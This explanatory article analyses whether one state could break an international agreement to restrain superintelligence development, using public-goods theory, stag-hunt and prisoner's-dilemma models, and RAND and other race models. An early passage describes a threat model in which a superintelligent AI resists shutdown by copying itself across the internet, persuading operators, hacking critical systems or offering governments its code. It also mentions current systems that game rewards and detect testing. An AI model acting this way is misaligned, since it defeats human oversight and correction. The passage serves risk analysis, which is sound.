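# Competition between nations and the risk that one state defies a global consensus on surviving advanced AI

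## What a survival consensus is and how one state could break it

A survival consensus is broad agreement among states that preventing AI from ending humanity matters more than winning the competition to build the most advanced AI. States may write it into a treaty or leave it as a shared priority. Either way, a single state can defeat it, which is not true of most international bargains. If every state but one stops building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, the last state could still build it and lose control of it. The other states' restraint would then only have delayed the catastrophe, and their people might die along with everyone else.

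Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates of that time in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are guesses about how fast others would reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

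### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it slightly more strictly, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is more capable still, and they suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. It could soon follow AGI, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI researcher, which can then build an even better one. A fast version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics doubt that the loop would run that fast.

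A treaty needs a more precise definition than "greatly exceeds". In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition describes the danger exactly, but no inspector could safely test whether an AI meets it. The draft therefore sets its limits much earlier in development, on large training runs and some kinds of research, and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is aiming at superintelligence.

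Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes and humans can no longer stop it. The argument that this could happen starts with how developers train AI. Training rewards a system for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while the trainers are watching. A system with the wrong goal could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need.

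Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that somebody would switch off a superintelligent system. Being switched off would defeat almost any goal the system had, so it would have a strong reason to prevent this. It could do so by copying itself across the internet, persuading its operators to leave it running, or breaking into critical systems to gain leverage. The paper also cites a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that such a system could send its code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose, and promise them world domination in return. If this reasoning holds, the only chance to stop the system is before it becomes superintelligent.

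Nobody is known to have built the kind of machine this argument concerns. Developers and outside evaluators have documented current systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and systems that can often tell when someone is testing them. Some of the premises therefore have observations behind them, but the later steps rest on argument. Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues cite, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human existence or that they pose none.

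A restraint agreement is a commitment between states to limit, slow or halt the development of the most dangerous AI. A state defects if it develops AI that the others have agreed not to develop, whether or not it signed the agreement. A government that shares the consensus and sincerely ranks survival above victory may still defect because it expects its rival to defect first.

There are two separate questions here: whether a safe transition to advanced AI requires states to agree on restraint, and whether one state acting alone could undo such an agreement. Some writers think no agreement is needed. If developers turned out to be able to control superintelligence anyway, an agreement could be both fragile and unnecessary. The bad case is one in which humanity needs the agreement and any single state can break it.

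### Sums and weakest links

Whether one state can break a survival consensus depends on how the states' efforts combine. Economists treat safety from a shared danger as a public good, which is available to everyone and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. If n states make efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the result is the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ for some public goods and the smallest single effort, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), for others.

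The benefit of cutting emissions depends on the total cut. If ten equal emitters each promise to cut ten units and one drops out, the world still gets ninety of the hundred units. A dyke around an island, however, protects everyone only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If nine landholders raise their stretches to five metres and the tenth stops at one, everybody is flooded when the sea rises above one metre. This is the weakest-link problem. Real cases are often less strict. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) use dyke building as an example in their study of "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still add some benefit.

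Free riding is less tempting in a weakest-link problem than it is with emissions. Someone who doesn't cut their emissions still benefits from the cuts others make, but a landholder who neglects their section of a shared dyke floods their own fields too. The danger is instead a landholder who can't build their section or who misjudges how high the sea will get. With AI, the defector to worry about is a government that believes its own superintelligence will stay under control.

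In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that contributions to AI safety combine in different ways. With common safety standards, each contribution adds to the total. With a technical breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a system will behave as intended, only one team has to succeed for everyone to benefit. They see unsafe development as the weakest link, because in any one location it could create risks for everyone, much as a disease that arises in one country crosses borders.

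That last claim holds only if a single uncontrolled system, built anywhere, could harm everyone, and if nobody could defend against it afterwards.

AI would be more like emissions if its damage stayed near its source or grew with the number of dangerous systems. An agreement among the largest developers would then remove most of the danger, and a lone holdout would restore only its own share. The damage would also not be worldwide if the defector kept control of what it built. Humanity would survive, but other states would face a different problem, the first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by reaching AGI or superintelligence before its rival. Some writers think this gain could extend to taking over the world. That is also a reason to fear defection, and perhaps a more vivid one for many governments, but it is not the catastrophe that a survival consensus exists to prevent.

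If defence is possible, other states can contain a breach, and an agreement can survive a few breaches. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is possible. They expect superintelligence to open up at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, in which attack takes few resources and defence is infeasibly difficult. Even where defenders would win in the long run, as they might in computer security, attackers could strike before anyone had repaired the weak points.

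The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His argument is about one state using AI against another state's missiles and submarines. It is much less reassuring about a system that pursues its own aims and does not need to win a war in the usual sense. States that had honoured a restraint agreement would also face the danger with weaker AI than the defector's. Nobody can test in advance how far AI resembles the dyke, so that remains a judgement.

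### Who could break it

A state could sign the agreement and secretly build the AI it prohibits, in a hidden facility or under cover of permitted work. The other members would keep restraining themselves, unaware that they had fallen behind. Suspicion can do damage even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding AI chips. They therefore emphasize verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping an agreement.

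A state can also break the consensus openly, by announcing its withdrawal or by making no effort to hide that it has stopped complying. Breakout time then matters most, meaning the time between the start of a breach and the moment when others can no longer stop it. The draft treaty would let existing AI chips keep running under supervision, and its drafters concede that a state that seized those chips for its own use might move fast. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters chose the milder rule so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and political will to make up for the shorter breakout time.

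A state that never joined the agreement is not bound by it, and inspectors have no right to enter. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had this problem for decades, since India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it. North Korea, which signed and then left, is an open leaver. The draft relies first on denying outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, then on sanctions, and as a last resort on disrupting their work.

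Those tools depend on the strongest states applying them. If the state leading AI development refuses any agreement, the others cannot easily cut off its supply of chips that its own companies design, and they have few threats that would deter it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues treat both the United States and China as essential, and their draft would give each a veto. If either refused to join, the agreement would not form, so there would be no breach to detect.

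Scher and colleagues think that, on present trends, a private company will build the first superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, and that between one and ten people would control it. Their draft requires each state to prohibit and prevent such development within its borders. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. A state with no AI programme of its own, and no wish to defy anyone, could become the weak point in the consensus by hosting someone else's programme.

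### Two games

Whether a state would want to defect depends heavily on how it ranks the possible outcomes, as two simple games from game theory show. In the tables below, states A and B each choose to restrain themselves or to defect. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested partners. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, no matter what the other does, but both get lighter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

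| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 for restraint and 4 for defection. If B defects, A gets 1 for restraint and 2 for defection. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A promise of restraint does not help unless something not shown in the table changes the payoffs.

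With more than two players, a lone defector can do more harm than a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) describes what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a foul-dealer, with disarmament as the main example. If all but one disarm, the holdout can subjugate the rest, leaving them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Swapping the 3s and the 4s in the first table turns it into this game.

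| Stag hunt | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to restrain itself if B does, and to defect if B defects. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, but both states prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt like this one, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the rational choice depends on what each player expects the other to do, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt*.

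Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) and defection gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, so a hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of the partner to hunt stag. Restraint requires more trust when the outcome of being the only one to hold back is worse, even between states that both want restraint.

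The game can also have many players and require all of them to cooperate, as when a single polluter is enough to spoil a lake. The dyke is the same kind of game, viewed from the position of each landholder deciding whether to build.

Researchers disagree about which of the two rankings fits AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that the ranking changes once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy, and that a moratorium can then serve a state's own interest.

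## Models of two rival states: when restraint is stable

Whether AI is more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much a state gains by being first, how much danger its haste adds, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Formal models treat these as variables and derive the choices that follow. In an early one, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams skimp on safety to win. More recent models directly address whether two states, usually the United States and China, would maintain mutual restraint. Nobody can measure these variables, but the models show which ones matter.

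### The RAND model

The simplest recent model comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time between baseline development of AGI and accelerated development, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI once it exists. If either country accelerated, both also lose c, which represents the danger of uncontrolled AI, misuse or war between great powers.

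Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Acceleration** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

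If the rival restrains itself, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B, and accelerating brings a loss of c, so the net gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so its gain from accelerating too is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

As long as being first is worth more than being second, that last gain is positive, so acceleration is the best reply to acceleration. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, acceleration is also the best reply to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the game is a coordination game with the same ranking of outcomes as the stag hunt.

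Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Then (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and costs of 10 and 25 fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Outcome for a country | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| It alone restrains itself | 34 | 19 |

With a cost c of 10, a country that breaks a promise of restraint moves from 60 to 66. With a cost of 25 it drops to 51, so it has no reason to break the promise unless it expects the rival to do so. Accelerating is worth 16 whatever the rival does, and it brings on the extra cost of 25 only if the rival was going to hold back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when 25p is more than 16, or when p is above 64%. A higher c lowers this threshold but never to zero, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however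 terrible the catastrophe.

This is because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In terms of the dyke, the model is a pure weakest-link problem, so a country gains no safety by being careful once its rival has stopped. Restraint also means less here than in most treaty proposals, because both countries keep working towards AGI and the careful course only makes it safer.

### Punishment when the first success ends the game

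Repetition can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If there is no known last round and the players care enough about the future, each can promise to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A single defection then brings a small gain in that round and losses in every later one.

AGI fits this pattern badly because it arrives only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in each round, but end the game when AGI arrives, which has a chance h of happening in any given round. A country that defects gets its better chance of being first only if AGI arrives in that round, before the rival responds. This is worth h(0.5 − x)(A − B). After that both race, so the defector will bear the cost c whenever AGI arrives. If we ignore for now what the countries earn from AI in the meantime, the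 threat of punishment deters defection when c is greater than h(0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16h with the numbers above.

At c = 10 the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game restraint can hold as long as h is below 62.5%. A round can represent the time a country needs to notice a breach and react. If countries react quickly compared with the breakout time, h is small and the threat of punishment works. If the defector is likely to finish before anyone reacts, h is close to one and the rule turns back into the one-shot rule, because a country that has already lost the race can't punish the defector.

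The model keeps h constant, which Abraham and colleagues name as a limitation, since the chance would probably rise as research advances. Suppose c is 10 and both countries know that h will one day pass 62.5%, after which they will race regardless. In the round before that happens, the threat of a race deters neither country, because the race is coming anyway, and a defector gains h(16 − 10). The same reasoning then applies to the round before that, and so on back to the present. An agreement that rests on the threat of punishment can therefore collapse years before the threat would fail. With c at 25 this doesn't happen, because defecting from mutual restraint is a loss in every round, with or without punishment.

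Earnings along the way can make restraint easier or harder. Suppose that each country picks one course and sticks to it, and that c is 10 and h is 10%. Restraint then holds if two careful countries each earn at least 0.67 more per round than a country racing alone would. That might be true if careful AI sold better or haste led to costly accidents. Restraint becomes harder if each faster model brings in more money than the last.

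### A leader and a laggard

The RAND model treats the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, let one of them be ahead, and let each state either race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. A winner that paused has none. The other quantities are:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's head start, with zero for equal rivals.
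- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control C falls on both states. C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The uncertainty σ determines how far luck can outweigh a head start.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^k, where k = 0.15/σ. This factor is about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

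Setting the expected payoffs of pausing and racing equal gives two thresholds for each state. Let Q be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It does better to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−k))Q − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^k − 1)Q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is at least |
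|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | any C | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". When the two states are equal, both race if C is below about 1.6 (Preemption). If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a stag hunt, in which either mutual pausing or mutual racing can last (Trust). Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In the fourth world, Subversion, which occurs only when one state is ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

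Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND model, where a country never holds back against a racing rival, however harmful a catastrophe would be. The models differ because in Roussel and colleagues' model only the winner's carelessness matters, so a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning and making the world safe. That chance is 18% between equally matched states at σ = 0.1, and it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If C is very large, that reduction outweighs the lost chance of victory.

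The thresholds fall when there is less to win or when cutting corners helps less. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, mutual pausing between equals becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because the outcome of the race then depends more on luck and less on cutting corners.

### The lone defector

A gap of 0.2 and a C of 2 produce the case in which one state breaks an arrangement that the other would keep. C is above both of the leader's thresholds and below both of the laggard's, so the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard races whatever the leader does. The formulas give these payoffs and risks:

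| Leader and laggard | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 | 14.6% |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 | 15% |

The laggard here would race even though it agrees with the leader that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The contest is winner-takes-all, and if both states pause, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning. Racing alone raises that chance to 38%, which makes the risk of catastrophe worth taking for a state that otherwise expects to lose.

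The leader can't easily deter the laggard from racing. If the laggard believed the leader would race in response, it would pause, since it gets 0.12 from pausing and −0.20 if both race. But the leader fears catastrophe enough that it would do better to keep pausing, for 0.51, than to race too, for 0.45. The laggard knows this, so it has little reason to believe a threat to race.

A bargain looks more promising. If the laggard defects, it gains 0.09 and the leader loses 0.37, so the leader could offer the laggard more than it gains by racing and still come out ahead. In the model, this amounts to lowering W. If the loser of a safe race could count on a little over a third of what the winner gets, the laggard would pause too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, report Stafford and Trager's related finding that a leader has reason to share some technology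 with a laggard in return for its leaving the race, provided the two are not too close in capability. However, the leader would have to keep any such promise after it has won, when nobody may be able to force it to.

The outcome depends on the size of the lead. With C still at 2, mutual pausing can last only if the gap is below about 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.17, the laggard races, and the leader races too because it is not far enough ahead to win carefully. Above 0.17, the leader pauses alone. The laggard still defects, but it succeeds less often as the gap grows, and at a gap of 0.5 the risk of catastrophe falls to 0.4%. If C is above about 4.2, the laggard does not defect from a mutual pause at any gap.

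These results depend on what the model means by a pause. The pause is meant to represent a moratorium, but it ends with someone building superintelligence safely. A leader that pauses while the laggard races keeps a 62% chance of winning because it is still building. A state that obeyed a real ban would not be building, so that figure would not apply to it.

Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, so that a lone racer is certain to finish. The risk of catastrophe is then 15% whether the leader stops or races. With W = 1, stopping gives the leader −0.30 and racing gives it 0.45, and this difference of 0.75 is the same for every value of C, so C doesn't affect the leader's choice. The leader no longer holds steady when its rival defects and, as in the RAND model, one side's racing makes the other race. A state's response to discovering a breach would thus depend on whether it has a careful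 programme of its own to fall back on.

### How likely doom has to be

Both models leave out the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, starts from that outcome. It responds to two sceptics of arms control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement near superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breakout is too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In Ash's view, a state that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has a superintelligence under control.

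In the post's model, W is the value of winning, and the loser loses the same amount. D is the loss to both sides if the winner loses control, which happens with probability q. If neither side builds, both get zero. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, and holding back is better, when

q > W/(W + D).

The game is a stag hunt above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. Ash's figure of 50% is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

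The fear of losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula, and the post concludes that no amount of it can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the fear does raise how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. Suppose D is nine times W and q is 20%. A state should then hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race is four times as bad as winning is good, the game is still a stag hunt, but the state must be at least 67% sure. The post describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

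A reader objected that the benefit of winning could be as large as the harm from doom, if the winner's values shape the whole future. The reader also thought leaders might value superintelligence as a way to avoid ageing and death. Either consideration would raise W, and therefore the threshold.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions. Two states are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the first to deploy wins V if the system does what its makers intend, which has probability π. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the state that waits expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so a state deploys as soon as V is greater than I/π, however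 large D is.

With I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, a state deploys once the prize is worth more than 20, but it can expect to profit only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these two values a "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

The cancellation occurs because a state in Tan's model chooses between deploying a system and letting its rival deploy an equally unsafe one at the same moment. Neither state can choose a world in which both wait. Tan says this explains the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, who describe the choice before a race begins, when the rival might still hold back, while Tan describes a race in which the rival accelerates by default. The models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, since the cost also drops out of the RAND model once the rival accelerates.

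Tan also expects verification to work better early than late. A state has time to be careful while monitoring shows that its rival is years from AGI, but it may rush out an unsafe system of its own once monitoring shows that the rival is about to finish. As a remedy, Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example with D = 100, the loser would need a guaranteed 45% of it.

Other writers have argued for one game or the other using simpler models or different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) obtains a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value their relative capability above absolute safety, so any state that slows down for safety feels less secure while the other races. The result depends largely on that assumption, because a disaster that ruins both states leaves their relative position unchanged and so gives them little reason to slow down. Boris Babic and Brian Wong,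 in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt, but the cooperation they describe includes trade and the avoidance of military misjudgements, which are easier to achieve than a halt to superintelligence.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player.

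A second RAND model contains both views. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

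So the dispute is mostly about payoffs. People who think losing control is both fairly likely and far worse than losing the race should expect a stag hunt, at least while neither side has started racing. Those who think it is unlikely, or no worse than domination by a rival, should expect a prisoner's dilemma.

### Assumed numbers and single-minded states

These payoffs are assumptions rather than observations. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a one in ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers disagree about a technology that doesn't exist, and the results are sensitive to the risk chosen. Mutual pausing between equals needs a C of 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk, 1.6 at 15%, and 0.6 at 30%.

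The threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to more than 21 when the risk goes from 15% to 30%, although one would expect a more dangerous race to deter more states. This happens because a single number in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Real shortcuts need not work like that, and some might add much danger but little speed.

The model's treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always achieves it, and a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict. σ has a large effect on the lone defector. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to make the laggard pause. No one knows which value is closer to the truth, so a government can't use the model to predict whether a rival some distance behind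 would keep an agreement.

Abraham and colleagues list possibilities that would change the incentives. Coming second might be better than coming first, if the follower can copy the leader cheaply. Haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows a country down. Two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, in which case one country's restraint would reduce the danger somewhat even if its rival kept racing.

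Both models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of preferences. The RAND model assumes that governments guide their companies and can always speed them up. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American president also plays a domestic game, with an election every four years, and that what wins it may be bad for the country in the long run. A company's leaders may gain from a race that badly harms their country. A government might also sincerely want restraint but fail to impose it, and in the tables it would look the same as one that chose to defect.

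### When only one state believes the risk is high

Most of these calculations assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the danger, but one government's doubt can be enough to start a race. In the RAND example, suppose one country puts the cost at 25 and the other at 10. The unworried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried country knows this and accelerates too, because that is its best reply. By its own estimate it ends up with 35, when mutual restraint would have given it 60. The same happens if a government only seems to doubt the danger and its rival is less than 64% confident that it will show restraint.

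Roussel and colleagues' thresholds allow more varied outcomes. When the two states are equals, one with C = 5 would pause if its rival also paused. But a rival with C = 1 races, so the state with C = 5 races too. A more worried state, with C = 10, would pause even while that rival raced, and the risk of catastrophe would still be about 12%.

With a gap of 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on which state is more worried. A leader with C = 5 pauses while a laggard with C = 1 races. Mutual restraint becomes possible if their beliefs are swapped, because a state that is far ahead gains little by hurrying and will hold back if the laggard does. The laggard is therefore the state that most needs convincing in this model.

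States can also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Tan considers a state that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. This gives the state an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state rates its own chance of success at 60% and the rival's at 50%, and D is 100, the premium is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no other value to it. Because the premium grows with D, two governments that take the danger seriously but trust only their own engineers can race harder than two that never considered the danger.

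Jensen and colleagues modeled what happens when an outsider helps the more careful side, for example with cheap compute. In their model, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and they disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Helping a developer that thought safety was much harder to achieve than its competitor did usually made a disaster less likely, but helping one that was only somewhat more cautious often made it more likely. A large enough subsidy puts its recipient so far ahead that it can stop worrying about speed, while a small one can leave both developers competing and still devoting compute to performance.

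## Models with many states: how the risk of one defector grows

Two-state models leave out a difficulty that grows with every additional state able to build dangerous AI. If safety is a weakest-link problem, one breach is enough, so what matters is the chance of at least one defection. Suppose each of n states defects with probability p, independently of the others. All of them keep the agreement with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one defection is

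1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each state independently has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is about 10% with two states and 40% with ten. To keep that chance below 10% with ten states, each state's chance of defecting would have to be about 1%. The risk also grows over time. A single state with a 5% chance of defecting each year has a 64% chance of defecting within 20 years, and among ten such states at least one would almost certainly defect in that time.

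### Why independence fails

The formula assumes that states decide independently, but some causes affect all of them at once. A discovery that made superintelligence look cheap to build or easy to control would tempt every government in the same year. In the extreme case, where ten states always act together, the chance of at least one defection is only 5%, but any defection involves all ten.

States also watch, pressure and copy each other. Inspections and sanctions can lower p, while fear that others will defect can raise it, and a larger group gives each state more to fear. In the RAND example with a cost of 25, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will. With the same payoffs but nine rivals, any of which could spoil the result, it must be about 95% sure of each. A state might therefore break an agreement with nine rivals that it would have kept with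 one.

In two recent models of AI firms, each firm's choice can depend heavily on what its rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only a careful pace is stable. At levels in between, either racing or a careful pace can last. A careful pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a defector can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, p would fall as the danger grew and as new capabilities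 became harder to hide.

### The unilateralist's curse

An agreement can fail even among states that want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the result affects everyone.

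In one model, several agents consider an initiative that has the same true value to everyone. Each agent estimates that value with some independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so that the initiative is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

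The formula is the same as for defection, but p is now the chance of an honest error. Such errors can happen even if no agent is biased. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be further off in a larger group. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

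Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

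The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. An agent that can't do this can ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, this means acting only if it estimates the initiative's value at more than 0.54 when there are two agents, or more than 1 when there are four. Agents can also leave the decision to a law, a majority vote or their best guess at how a vote would go, while keeping their private opinions. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until a conference could settle the safety questions.

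Mavericks have sometimes been right, however. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, but concede that conformity would do harm in a group already too reluctant to act. It is also unclear who should vote. States that judged a technology too dangerous may never have acquired it, so a vote among the states that have it would favour its supporters.

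National laws don't solve the problem between nations, because the work can go ahead in whichever country's government views it most favorably. The unilateralist's curse also operates in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it, the government with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it. A restraint agreement is therefore vulnerable both to that government and to the one most optimistic about superintelligence, which can go ahead and build it.

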